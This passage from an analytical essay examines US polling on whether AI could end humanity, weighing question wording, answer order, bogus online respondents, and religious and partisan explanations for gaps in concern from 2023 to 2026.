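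The new design also showed that naming a cause can raise concern. Before YouGov mentioned any particular threat, 43 percent of respondents were concerned about the end of the human race. When asked about specific causes, 46 percent were concerned about AI and 66 percent about nuclear weapons. Anyone concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity should also be concerned about humanity ending, so at least 23 percent of respondents gave inconsistent answers. YouGov calls this an example of the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a specific event more probable than a general one that includes it. A simpler possibility is that people had no particular cause in mind when they answered the general question.

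Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, made a similar criticism of AI Impacts' survey of researchers about extinction. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he argues that such questions inherently promote the idea that AI is an existential threat. YouGov's result gives his point some support for the public, but only to a limited extent, because naming AI added far less concern than naming nuclear weapons did.

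One in ten respondents expressed concern about all nine causes, including an alien invasion. They may have been answering carelessly, but about 40 percent of the remaining respondents were also concerned about AI.

YouGov also tested its question about a six-month pause by giving each respondent one of three versions at random:

| Version | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| No arguments | 57% | 22% |
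| Technology leaders' call for a pause and their fears | 61% | 19% |
| The same, with the critics' reply | 60% | 20% |

YouGov concluded that wording had little effect. But each group had about 333 people, so the margin of error on the 4-point difference between the first two versions is about 7.5 points, before accounting for weighting. The experiment rules out a very large effect, but the leaders' message could have added as much as 11 points.

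The change was bigger where the wording stayed the same. In the first poll, 69 percent supported a pause after reading the leaders' message, 8 points more than in the second, which exceeds the margin of error of roughly 5 points. The first poll took place closer to the publication of the open letter, and its respondents had answered different questions beforehand. Either difference could have mattered more than whether the question included an argument.

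The gaps between groups can change even when the total does not. If the redesign had raised concern by 4 points among Republicans and lowered it by 4 among an equal number of Democrats, the total would have stayed the same while the party gap changed by 8 points. YouGov's article on the second poll compares age groups and users of AI but not the parties. With perhaps 280 Republicans and 330 Democrats in the sample, the margin of error on a party gap would have been about 8 points, so even an 8-point change would have been hard to detect.

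The age gap remained in the second poll, where 60 percent of adults under 30 and 30 percent of those 65 and over were concerned about AI ending humanity. The gap was about as wide for concern about humanity ending from any cause, at 62 to 29 percent. Much of the age difference over AI may therefore reflect how readily people worry about extinction in general, and the same could be true of differences by party or religion in other polls.

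### The order of questions and answers

In the Reuters/Ipsos topline, AI is the third item in the list of worries, after immigration and a possible default on the national debt. The list is followed by four statements about AI, none of them favourable, in this order: that it will have consequences beyond people's control, that it is bad for humanity, that it may risk the future of humankind, and that companies that replace workers with it should pay a penalty.

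Ipsos does not mention randomising the order of the statements. If it used the printed order, respondents reached the statement about humankind soon after most had agreed that people would lose control of AI's consequences. Some may have agreed again to stay consistent, but only 52 percent agreed with the statement in between, so many did not agree automatically. Randomising would have spread the effect across the four statements without removing it, because each would still have appeared among other criticisms of AI.

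The run of negative statements could have widened the party gap only if it influenced Republicans more than Democrats. There is some reason to doubt that it did, because Republicans were already 6 points more likely to be concerned about the increased use of AI in a question that appears before all four statements in the topline. But that question followed one on immigration, which worried 83 percent of Republicans and 54 percent of Democrats. Thinking about immigration might have made some Republicans more anxious.

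Before answering Morning Consult's questions on concern, respondents read that Elon Musk and others had called for a pause and that some technology companies claimed to have seen signs of artificial general intelligence. Musk's name might have influenced conservatives and liberals differently, but Morning Consult did not test a version without it, so its effect on the answers is unknown.

The order of the answers also matters, since inattentive people tend to choose options near the top of a list. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, measured this in a Pew Research Center survey of 11,114 people. The share saying that undocumented immigrants should not be allowed to stay legally was 43 percent when that answer came first and 34 percent when it came second. Across 13 questions, coming first raised an answer's share by an average of 7 points, with an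 increase of 11 points among people under 30 and 3 among those 65 and over.

Ipsos lists "strongly agree" and "very concerned" first. If respondents saw the options in that order, some of the agreement and concern came from people who chose the first option while barely reading. Democrats are younger on average than Republicans, so this effect should have raised the Democratic figures slightly more and made the Republican lead look smaller.

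### Views that people may not hold

A deeper objection is that most Americans had no opinion on whether AI might end humanity until a pollster asked. They had heard little about AI and had rarely discussed this risk. On this view, their answers were quick reactions to the question's wording and would not predict how they vote or whom they trust.

Morning Consult's figures partly support the objection. Among people who had heard little or nothing about artificial general intelligence or the singularity, 25 percent had no opinion about an existential threat, compared with 6 percent of those who had heard more. But half of the less informed group said they were concerned. They could have been drawing on general unease about technology or on a film they had seen.

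Some totals were stable, which counts against the strongest version of the objection. YouGov found that 46 percent were concerned under each of two different designs, and Rethink Priorities found nearly the same level of daily worry in April and June. But a total can stay constant while individuals change their minds in both directions. Pollsters would need to question the same people twice to find out whether their views are settled.

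Pollsters could also ask how firmly people hold their answers. In their 2026 study of a public event at Harvard, Kestin and Soares asked people before and after the event to rate their confidence in their estimate of the risk, from "pure guess" to "firm, unchangeable view". They also asked how much people had previously heard about the arguments. Ipsos and Morning Consult didn't ask how firm people's views were, so a party gap in their polls could reflect a difference in first impressions.

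No published experiment appears to have randomised the wording of an existential-threat question and compared the effect on Republicans and Democrats. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) uses reading packets to test whether describing AI in human terms changes people's views, including their views on loss of human control. It tests the effect of what people read before a survey, so it cannot show how much the words "could" or "agree" contributed to the 2023 totals. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) comes closer because it includes some reversed questions about supporting or opposing regulation, but the researchers did not systematically vary the wording because they wanted to keep the survey short.

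### Careless and bogus respondents

One result in Morning Consult's poll is hard to believe. Among the 235 respondents of non-Christian faiths, 52 percent said they had heard "a lot" about artificial general intelligence, compared with 18 percent of all adults and 50 percent of people who used AI every week. Forty-six percent of the non-Christian group also claimed to use AI weekly, compared with 16 percent of all adults.

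Some of this could be real, since Americans of non-Christian faiths may be more likely to live in cities, hold advanced degrees or work with technology. But the figure among people with postgraduate degrees was only 43 percent, so education alone probably doesn't explain it. Some people who were not answering seriously may also have chosen an uncommon religion and then claimed to know a lot about AI.

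Opt-in panels attract bogus respondents because they pay for completed surveys. Pew Research Center's *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls from Bogus Respondents* (2020) compared six online sources, using more than 60,000 interviews. It found that bogus respondents made up about 4 to 7 percent of widely used opt-in samples, and that they tended to choose positive answers instead of answering at random. In a later Pew opt-in survey, 12 percent of adults under 30 said they had a licence to operate a nuclear submarine, although the true figure rounds to zero.

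Mercer found the problem again in 2024, when 10 percent of respondents said they had visited the International Space Station. Seven percent answered yes to at least 10 of 15 yes/no questions. Removing people who failed trap questions like the one about the space station reduced the 7 percent to 1 percent, but some of the effect of answer order remained.

The pattern of suspicious answers in Morning Consult's poll only partly matches Pew's findings. Men failed Mercer's trap questions more often than women did, and college graduates failed them more often than people with some college education. In Morning Consult's poll, 42 percent of Democratic men said they had heard "a lot" about artificial general intelligence, compared with 9 percent of Democratic women. Careless answers may partly explain why Democratic men were so much more likely than Democratic women to be very concerned about an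 existential threat. But bogus respondents also tend to claim to be young or Hispanic, and those groups were not far above average, at 23 percent of people under 35 and 21 percent of Hispanics.

The effect of bogus respondents on the party gap depends on which side they claim to be on. According to Mercer, people who said yes to almost everything in an earlier Pew study claimed to have voted for Biden over Trump by margins of 34 to 51 points. In 2024 they favoured Trump, which suggests that many name the winner. In a 2023 poll, they would mostly appear among Biden's 2020 voters. If they also tended to agree that AI threatened humankind, they would have raised the figure for Biden voters and made Trump voters' lead in the Reuters story look smaller than it was.

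Bogus respondents could also have hidden a modest Republican lead in Morning Consult's poll. Suppose that 8 percent of its respondents were bogus, that 70 percent of them claimed to have voted for Biden and the rest for Trump, and that all of them said they were very concerned. Without them, 59 percent of Biden voters and 62 percent of Trump voters would have been at least somewhat concerned, a gap of 3 points instead of 1. The gap on the "very concerned" answer would have been about 4 points instead of zero. Even under these extreme assumptions, the Republican lead would be smaller than the one Reuters reported.

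Respondents who claimed every activity and every worry probably account for little of the higher concern among people who use AI. In YouGov's second poll, 63 percent of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37 percent of people who never used them. Indiscriminate answers should also have raised AI users' concern about nuclear weapons, but the two groups were almost equally concerned about nuclear weapons.

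The evangelical gap in the Reuters/Ipsos poll is more exposed. People who say yes to everything would also say yes when asked whether they are evangelical. Suppose that Ipsos asked this as a yes/no question, that a quarter of its sample counted as evangelical, and that genuine evangelicals strongly agreed at the same 24 percent rate as other Christians. About 10.5 percent of the evangelical group would then have to be bogus respondents who strongly agreed:

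0.105 × 100 + 0.895 × 24 ≈ 32 percent

That is roughly 116 people, or 2.6 percent of the sample, well below the share of bogus respondents that Pew found in opt-in polls. The calculation assumes that Ipsos had not already removed such people and that none of them were in the comparison group. Morning Consult's online poll is some evidence against this explanation. Its evangelical group would have attracted the same kind of respondent, but evangelicals in that poll were no more likely than other Christians to be very concerned.

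## Why might Trump voters and evangelicals have been more worried?

None of the 2023 polls asked worried respondents whether religion or politics was the reason, so every explanation of the two gaps is an inference. These explanations usually start with a belief or trait that was more common among evangelicals or Trump voters and consider whether it is associated with fear of AI. Beliefs about the end of the world are the most obvious candidate for evangelicals, but they could either raise or lower that fear. Distrust of scientists is a better explanation for Republicans' general dislike of AI than for a specific fear of extinction. Differences in age, sex, education and use of AI explain little, and some of them should have made both groups less worried.

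An explanation also has to fit the polls that showed no gap. Theology and trust in science hardly change within six weeks, so neither can explain by itself why Ipsos found differences in May that Morning Consult had not in April. At most, they can explain why a group might respond differently to one kind of question.

### Beliefs about the end of the world

Many Christians expect Jesus to return during or after a time of great turmoil. Someone who thinks that time is near might see a powerful and poorly understood technology as part of the turmoil. In April 2022, Pew Research Center asked 10,156 adults from its probability-based panel whether "we are living in the end times", and 39 percent said yes. The table shows the results by religious group, in percent.

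| Group | Living in the end times | Jesus will probably or definitely return in their lifetime | The world will get worse before he returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historically Black Protestant | 76 | 22 | 27 |
| Evangelical Protestant | 63 | 21 | 44 |
| Mainline Protestant | 35 or fewer | 6 | 18 |
| Catholic | 27 | 7 | 15 |
| No religious affiliation | 23 | – | – |
| All adults | 39 | 10 | 20 |

The belief in the last column is close to what theologians call premillennialism, and it makes it easiest to read AI as a sign of the end times. Evangelicals were far more likely than any other group to hold it, but an equal share of them (45 percent) thought it impossible to know what would happen before Jesus returned.

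Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think they were living in the end times, so the belief could also add to the party gap. But it was most common among Protestants in historically Black churches, who mostly vote for Democrats, which limits its effect on the gap.

A rough calculation shows how closely the belief would have to go with fear of AI to produce the evangelical gap that Reuters reported. Forty-seven percent of all Christians thought they were living in the end times. If evangelicals are 40 percent of Christians, the share among other Christians is:

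(47 − 0.40 × 63) ÷ 0.60 ≈ 36 percent

Evangelicals would then be 27 points more likely to hold the belief. For that to produce an 8-point gap in strong agreement about AI and humankind, people who held the belief would have to be about 30 points more likely than everyone else to agree strongly. Since 26 percent of the whole sample agreed strongly, the rates would be roughly 44 percent among those who held the belief and 14 percent among everyone else. That is possible, but the difference would be far larger than any Reuters or Ipsos published between groups on AI.

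The same calculation rules out end-times belief as the main reason Christians were more concerned than people with no religion in Morning Consult's poll. End-times belief could have produced that 14-point gap only if about 71 percent of believers in the end times and 12 percent of everyone else were very concerned.

Psychologists have since measured how such beliefs relate to perceived danger. In *End of world beliefs are common, diverse*, Billet, White and colleagues (2026) developed a questionnaire in six pilot studies with 2,079 people, then surveyed 1,409 Americans who were Catholic, mainline Protestant, evangelical, Jewish, Muslim or not religious. The questionnaire covers five beliefs: how soon the world will end, whether humans will cause it, whether God or another supernatural force will, how much control the respondent has over it, and whether it will be good or bad. About a third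 of the Americans surveyed thought the world would end in their lifetime.

The researchers then assigned each person at random to one of five kinds of global risk, as Petrova (2026) describes in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*. One kind was technological risk, which included unregulated AI. Participants rated how severe the risk was and how much harm from it they would tolerate. They also rated their support for extreme measures against it, such as martial law or spending a massive part of the national budget.

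People who thought the world would end soon saw the risks as more severe and supported extreme measures more. People who thought humans would cause the end also saw the risks as more severe, while those who thought God would cause it supported extreme measures less. These links held after the researchers controlled for political conservatism, neuroticism, conspiratorial thinking and religious fundamentalism.

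Evangelicals, along with Muslims, were the most likely to expect the end of the world to have a divine cause, and tended to see the end more positively than other groups. An evangelical's beliefs can therefore both raise and lower concern about AI. Believing that the end is near makes a new danger look more serious. But believing that God has settled when and how the world will end rules out AI ending it first, and expecting a better world to follow leaves less to dread. In DW's *American apocalypse* (2026), Billet said that people who expect a utopia afterwards, and a role for themselves in bringing it about, can tolerate threats that distress others.

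People who expected God to end the world were less willing to act, but that does not necessarily mean they were less afraid. A person might consider AI extremely dangerous and still see no point in trying to stop it. Ipsos asked only whether AI could put the future of humankind at risk, so the sense that the end is near may have mattered more. If so, evangelicals would agree more readily with Ipsos' statement than with a call for governments to reduce the risk.

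The study is only indirect evidence about AI. Participants were split among five kinds of risk, so about 280 would have considered technology, a category that also included disinformation. Only the risk each person considered was assigned at random, so the study cannot show that people's beliefs about the end of the world caused their answers.

Billet found that some people took "the end of the world" to mean human extinction, while others took it to mean the collapse of civilisation or its transformation into something better. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* that many religious traditions describe catastrophic but temporary upheavals, not the permanent end of humankind. A Christian who expects Jesus to return to a living humanity has a reason to reject the idea that AI will cause extinction,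 but can still accept that it "may risk the future of humankind". This could help explain why there was a gap on Ipsos' statement but not on a stricter one. It doesn't explain Morning Consult's result, because that poll left "existential threat" undefined and respondents could read it just as loosely.

Research on environmental attitudes shows the same ambiguity. *Eco-anxiety, Psychology, and Theological Beliefs About Creation*, a study of the Church of England, summarises American work in which belief in divine control over the Earth's fate tended to reduce environmental concern. A review passage in *Towards an understanding of the impact of micro- and macro-manifestations of religiosity* calls the evidence on end-times belief and climate attitudes mixed, and describes young evangelicals who saw the apocalypse more as renewal than as destruction.

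Evangelicals in Morning Consult's poll were more likely than other Christians to be very unconcerned about an existential threat, and very slightly more likely to think that existing AI could definitely pose one. Beliefs that alarm some people and reassure others would produce that pattern. But this explanation is hard to refute because it would fit more worry, less worry or a mixture of both. To test it, a pollster would have to ask the same people about AI and about how and when they expect the world to end, and who or what they think will end it.

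### Human uniqueness

According to Genesis, God made human beings in his own image. Christians have concluded from this that people have a worth and a role that no other creature shares. A machine that talks, reasons and outperforms people can look like a challenge to that status, or like an attempt by its makers to take God's place. If this explanation is right, religious people are uneasy about AI because of what it implies about human beings, and some of that unease affects their answers when pollsters ask about threats to humanity.

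The doctrine can also be reassuring. In June 2023, delegates to the annual meeting of the Southern Baptist Convention, a mostly evangelical body and America's largest Protestant denomination, adopted a resolution titled *On Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies*. The convention's policy arm, ERLC (2023), called it the first definitive statement on the ethics of AI by a national denomination. The resolution warns of "dangerous and dehumanizing outcomes" and of companies that sacrifice human dignity for profit. It accepts that AI will surpass people in particular ways, but bases human worth on God's gift rather than on ability, so a more capable machine does not reduce that worth.

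The delegates came close to dismissing the danger that AI could end the world. They wanted to approach AI with "eschatological hope rather than uncritical embrace or fearful rejection" (eschatology is the doctrine of last things). They affirmed that God will end the world in his own time and that no technology "will ever be able to usurp the sovereignty and power of God". The resolution does not mention extinction or the loss of human control over AI. An evangelical who followed it closely would have reason to worry about AI's effect on dignity and work, but also to disagree with Ipsos' statement about humankind.

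Southern Baptist delegates voted on the resolution about a month after the Reuters/Ipsos interviews, so it could not have shaped those answers. It is evidence of what committed Southern Baptists believed in 2023, but delegates to a national meeting may think about doctrine more than other people who tell a pollster they are evangelical.

Catholic leaders have made human uniqueness just as central. The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), a formal letter on church teaching, is about "safeguarding the human person in the time of Artificial Intelligence". Leo signed it on 15 May 2026, too late to affect the 2023 polls, but the belief behind it is ancient, and Catholics already held it in 2023.

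The belief that people are made in the image of God does not easily explain why evangelicals were more worried than other Christians. If it made people fear AI, Catholics and mainline Protestants should have feared it as well, and evangelicals would have stood out only if they held the belief more firmly or applied it more often. The doctrine fits Morning Consult's results better, since both groups of Christians in the poll were more concerned than people with no religion about every aspect of AI it covered. But this is weak evidence, because Morning Consult did not ask about the doctrine, and people who believe in God differ from those who don't in many other ways.

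### Experiments on religion and acceptance of AI

Some experimental evidence counts against the idea that faith makes people wary of AI. In *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, marketing researchers Karataş and Cutright (2023) reported eight preregistered experiments with 2,462 people. Those who had been thinking about God were more willing to consider an AI system's recommendations on matters ranging from food and films to mutual funds and dental procedures. They proposed that this happens because thinking about God makes people feel small and reminds them that human advisers are fallible. A further study of 53,563 people in 21 countries linked religion to the use of automated financial advice.

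The experimental result has not held up well. *Does thinking about God increase acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making?* (Moore, Schroeder and colleagues, 2024) reports close replications of the five online experiments, which found no effect distinguishable from zero. FORRT's replication database entry, *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, lists correlations of 0.03 or less. At 0.03, the reminder of God would account for less than a thousandth of the variation in people's answers.

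Moore and colleagues did not repeat the other three experiments and could not say why the results differed. In *Reply to Moore et al*, Karataş and Cutright (2024) pointed to how well participants followed the exercise and what they already thought of AI. *Do Religious Primes Increase Risk Taking?* reports two replications, with 1,104 people in all, that also failed to support a claim that reminders of God make people take more risks.

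Surveys give somewhat better evidence that religious people are open to AI. *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, Law and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 695 Americans in two preregistered studies in March and September 2025. People who called themselves religious, or who prayed and attended services more often, were more likely to seek moral advice from chatbots. This seemed to be mainly because they sought moral advice from more sources of every kind and, to a lesser extent, because they saw chatbots as more of an authority on moral questions. The studies were correlational and used a paid online panel, where careless respondents can create links between unrelated answers.

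Kozak and Fel found that Polish students with strong religious beliefs were more prone to fear AI. However, *How sociodemographic factors relate to trust in artificial intelligence* found that more religious students in Poland and the United Kingdom trusted AI more.

Learning about AI may also make people less religious. In *Exposure to automation explains religious declines*, Jackson, Yam and colleagues (2023) assigned 1,400 people to read about advances in either AI or other sciences, and found that reading about AI lowered religious conviction. If that happens outside the laboratory, some of the people most familiar with AI will have become less religious because of it. A single poll would show only that less religious people knew more about AI.

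None of these studies measured fear of extinction. A person can ask a chatbot for moral advice, or let a program choose a mutual fund, and still think that much more powerful systems could endanger humanity. But the studies are evidence against the simpler idea that religious people are averse to AI itself.

### Distrust of scientists and technology companies

The most common explanation for the party gap is a difference in trust. People who doubt the motives or competence of those who build a technology have reason to expect harm from it. If Republicans trusted scientists and technology companies less than Democrats did, they might have been more likely to agree with any criticism of AI, including the statement about humankind.

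Some research supports the part about scientists. Palm and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Yang and others, which found that conservatives trusted scientists less and that people who trusted scientists were more supportive of AI. They also cite Castelo and Ward, who found in 2021 that conservatives were more likely to distrust AI and avoid using it. Both studies compared people by ideology rather than party, though the two overlap.

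A May 2024 survey by Palm and colleagues gives an idea of how much trust could matter. They asked whether science can overcome almost any problem or creates new ones, which is closer to measuring optimism about science than trust in scientists. Each additional point of optimism went with 0.17 points less concern about AI, both on seven-point scales. If the average Republican were a full point less optimistic than the average Democrat, which would be a large difference, Republicans would be 0.17 points more concerned, less than the 0.27-point gap between women and men.

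Palm and colleagues found almost no difference in concern between the parties after controlling for optimism about science. If Republicans were more concerned because they were less optimistic, the difference would have appeared in the model as an effect of optimism rather than party. The result is therefore compatible with this explanation but is not evidence for it.

There is less evidence about attitudes to technology companies. Palm and colleagues found that concern about AI was 0.17 points lower for each step up in support for giving Silicon Valley freedom to innovate. It isn't obvious which party would have favoured that freedom more in 2023. Republicans have generally been warier of regulating business, but many conservatives also accused the large technology companies of censoring them. The findings that Palm and colleagues cite on trust in companies do not compare the parties.

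Distrust can also make people less likely to believe that AI is an existential threat. In spring 2023, the people warning of catastrophe were largely scientists and the heads of AI companies. Someone who distrusted them might have disliked the companies' products but dismissed the warnings as self-promotion or an attempt to keep out competitors. This fits YouGov's June poll, in which Republicans were 11 points more likely than Democrats to see AI's overall effect as negative but no more likely to endorse the scientists' and executives' statement on extinction.

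Distrust also fits part of the Reuters/Ipsos poll, where Republicans gave more negative answers about AI in general. But the party gap was about as large on the statement about the future of humankind, which Ipsos did not attribute to anyone. Distrust may raise or lower worry depending on whether the poll names the source of a statement. Morning Consult's poll does not fit this idea well, because it mentioned the call for a pause by Elon Musk and others and found no party gap even on the current state of AI. Cues from politicians may also have played a role, but few politicians had taken a clear position by May 2023.

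### Familiarity, age, sex and education

Studies often find that people who know more about AI or use it more are less worried about it. Palm and colleagues found that concern was 0.26 points lower among people who used tools such as ChatGPT, and they cite German research in which people who knew more about AI saw lower risks and more benefits. If evangelicals and Trump voters used AI less than other people, unfamiliarity might explain their worry.

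In the 2023 polls, however, people who used AI more were more concerned about extinction. In the second YouGov poll of April, people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were 26 points more likely to be concerned than those who never used them, and Morning Consult's weekly users were more concerned than non-users. If evangelicals and Trump voters did use AI less, that should have made them less worried about an existential threat.

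The two sets of results can be reconciled. Palm and colleagues asked about scam calls, robot carers and other applications, which may seem less alarming to someone who has used AI. The risk of extinction depends on how capable AI might become, and regular users in April 2023 had seen it improve rapidly. Age explains only part of the 26-point gap between users and non-users. Young people used AI more and were also more concerned, but the gap between adults under 30 and those 65 and over was 30 points. For age alone to explain the difference, even if every frequent user had been under 30, nearly everyone who never used AI would have had to be 65 or over.

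Age itself could shift the party gap by only about a point. It also poorly explains the evangelical gap, since evangelicals are older on average than the people Reuters compared them with, and older people in YouGov's poll were less concerned about AI. Concern about nuclear weapons and world war hardly varied with age, but 13 percent of people 65 and over thought humanity was at least somewhat likely to end within a decade, compared with 30 percent of those under 30.

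Differences between men and women are too small to matter here. Women were more concerned than men in the survey by Palm and colleagues, and they are more likely than men to be Democrats. If 55 percent of Democrats and 47 percent of Republicans were women, this would make Democrats more concerned than Republicans by about 0.02 points on the seven-point scale, which is the opposite of the difference to be explained.

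Education is a slightly more promising explanation. Trump voters were less likely than Biden voters to have a degree, and Palm and colleagues found that less educated people were less supportive of developing AI and more likely to think its risks outweighed its benefits. But education made no detectable difference to concern. Like distrust, it may help explain why Republicans viewed AI more negatively overall, but not why they would expect a catastrophe in particular. People without degrees were also more likely to think they were living in the end times, so even if a poll found them more worried, it would still be unclear whether education or religion was responsible.

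Age and religion may interact, which these separate comparisons would miss. According to UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?*, the study by Billet and colleagues found that belief in the end of the world generally declined with age but stayed level or rose among evangelicals and Muslims. If believing the end is near makes AI seem more dangerous, the gap in concern about AI between evangelicals and other people should widen with age. Neither Reuters nor Morning Consult published evangelicals' answers by age.

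## Did worry about AI become a partisan issue?

Worry about AI in general did become a partisan issue, but the more worried party switched from Republicans to Democrats. In August 2023, Republicans were 13 points more likely than Democrats to feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. By June 2025 the two parties were level, and in 2026 Democrats were more worried, by more than 20 points on some questions. There is much less evidence about extinction. The parties hardly differed on it in most polls of 2023, and Democrats were 9 points higher on the closest measure from 2026.

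### What elite-cue theory predicts

Most people cannot study every political question, so they often adopt the positions of leaders they trust. Political scientists call the signals that leaders send "elite cues". *Who Gets to Come In?* (2025), a study of attitudes to immigration, traces the idea to John Zaller, who argued in 1992 that people in government and the media shape public opinion about politics. It also summarises 2002 work by Gilens and Murakawa, who thought cues were more likely to succeed when an issue is complex, when people know little about politics, and when the cue fits what they already believe. Citizens often disagree even with expert opinion when politicians they favour challenge it.

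AI met these conditions in 2023. It was complex, and most Americans had heard only a little about it. But they had no party position to follow.

The theory predicts that before leaders take sides on such an issue, party gaps should be small or vary from poll to poll, and big news should move both parties in the same direction. Once the parties' leaders disagree, each party's supporters should move toward their own side, most of all on the points the leaders argue about. Supporters should move less where their own party's leaders contradict one another.

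Under this theory, either party could be the more worried one. If a Democratic president regulated AI and a Republican president promoted it, Democrats should become more worried and Republicans less, whatever the gap was before.

Cues also influence only people who notice them, and the people who know least about AI are the least likely to do so, even though they have the most use for cues. Public opinion may therefore take years to follow the leaders. Gilens and Murakawa themselves thought it was unclear how much people rely on cues.

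### Fear and remedies in 2023

Even where Republicans and Democrats were equally afraid of AI in 2023, they often disagreed about what to do. In a January Monmouth University poll, 70 percent of Democrats, 56 percent of independents and 36 percent of Republicans favoured a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates drug approval.

In the May Reuters/Ipsos poll, Republicans were 8 points more likely than Democrats to agree that AI could put the future of humankind at risk. But only 57 percent of Republicans wanted companies that replace workers with AI to pay a penalty, compared with 70 percent of Democrats.

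Republicans and Democrats had argued about federal agencies and penalties on business for decades, so respondents could answer these questions by applying their usual views, without a cue about AI.

Rethink Priorities found a similar contrast in April. It reused Monmouth's comparison with the FDA, and Democrats again favoured such regulation more than Republicans or independents did. But it found no difference by political identity on a pause in some AI research. The researchers suggested that people may have pictured laboratories pausing voluntarily, without government involvement, or that some people disliked the FDA as a model. YouGov's June poll supports the first idea, since Republicans were more likely than Democrats to favour a six-month pause.

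By September, AI Impacts had reviewed the year's polls and judged that support for regulation was similar among Democrats and Republicans. That seems to conflict with the 34-point gap in the Monmouth poll, but many of the questions in the review didn't mention a federal agency. Ipsos asked whether "unchecked development of AI" was a bigger risk than government regulation slowing it down, and 75 percent chose unchecked development. In a survey for AIPI, 72 percent wanted to slow AI down and 12 percent wanted to speed it up. A Republican who distrusts the federal government can choose the cautious answer to both questions without endorsing a new agency.

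Wording is probably not the whole explanation. Rethink Priorities and Monmouth asked almost the same question, yet Rethink Priorities estimated support at 70 percent and Monmouth at 55 percent. Monmouth's poll came before GPT-4 and the open letter, and Republicans may have become more supportive of regulation by April, when Rethink Priorities ran its poll. "Similar" is also vague. Rethink Priorities found sizable support in every group, which a reviewer could reasonably call agreement even where one party was well ahead. AI Impacts does not give its evidence for the judgement in its review.

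### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

A study of local politicians suggests that Republicans did change their minds in this period. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) analysed surveys of elected officials in counties, municipalities and townships, with 524 respondents in spring 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys.

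The share of officials who agreed that the government should regulate AI rose from 43 to 68 percent among Republicans and from 75 to 84 percent among Democrats. The gap between the parties halved, from 32 points to 16.

The margin of error on that 16-point change is about 11 points before accounting for weighting, so chance alone probably doesn't explain it. But the difference between the parties' trends was not statistically significant in the researchers' regression, which used the full five-point answer scale and corrected for the large number of tests. Each survey also reached different officials, so the results cannot show that individuals changed their minds.

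The officials disagreed more about how to govern AI than about what it would do. In the regression, Republicans and Democrats differed by about 0.7 points on regulation, on a five-point scale. They differed by 0.3 to 0.4 points on AI's effects on physical health and quality of life, with Republicans more pessimistic, and showed no detectable difference on the other effects in the survey. The survey did not cover human extinction.

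Voters also take cues from local officials. Republican voters who listened to them in mid-2023 would have heard growing support for regulation. Hatz and colleagues saw signs that the parties were converging, but warned that the public might later follow partisan cues on policy.

### The positions leaders took

President Biden signed an executive order on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI in October 2023. It set new standards for safety and security, added protections for citizens and workers, and required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal it, and Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

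Trump then made rapid development the goal. His administration published an action plan in July 2025 that favoured fewer rules and more data centres, and in December he signed an order directed against state AI laws. The Washington Times (2026) described a policy of deregulation, infrastructure expansion and national competitiveness. In a February 2026 interview with NBC News, Trump compared fears that AI would destroy jobs with earlier fears about the internet, according to a story reposted by the blog The Greek Courier (2026). *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that by the autumn even the heads of leading AI companies were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. Trump opposed a slowdown because it might give China an advantage.

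Some other Republicans supported limits on AI. In May 2025, two evangelical leaders who had supported Trump, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, wrote to him favouring AI tools but opposing machines that people could not control. In July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from Trump's budget bill, after Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, turned against the ban. Josh Hawley, another Republican senator, worked with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal on bills to regulate advanced AI. In October, the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence.

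Democratic leaders were not united either. California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a far-reaching AI safety bill in 2024 and signed a milder one the next year.

From 2025 the clearest cue came from Trump, and it concerned the speed and regulation of AI. Few leaders of either party told voters what to think about extinction. If voters take cues from party leaders, the partisan gap should have moved most on speed and regulation and least on extinction.

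### How the party gap moved

The longest series on general concern comes from Pew Research Center's question about AI in daily life. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports that the share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited rose from 31 percent in 2021 to 46 percent in 2023. Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025) puts the Republican share about 15 points higher in both years, so it must have risen by about as much. Concern grew in both parties over the period in which ChatGPT was released, as the theory predicts for a time when leaders had not yet taken sides.

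After 2023 the parties moved in opposite directions. The table adds two questions about confidence from Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) and the question on increased use that Ipsos asked for Reuters and repeated in 2026. It shows the percentage giving the more worried or sceptical answer. A positive gap means that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to give that answer.

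| Question | Date | Republicans | Democrats | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Anderson and Bishop) | August 2023 | 59 | 46 | +13 |
| | June 2025 | 50 | 51 | −1 |
| Concerned about the increased use of AI (Ipsos) | May 2023 | 75 | 69 | +6 |
| | June 2026 | 71 | 80 | −9 |
| Little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly (Pew Research Center) | 2024 | 60 | 59 | +1 |
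| | February 2026 | 53 | 65 | −12 |
| Little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively (Pew Research Center) | 2024 | 70 | 54 | +16 |
| | February 2026 | 61 | 74 | −13 |

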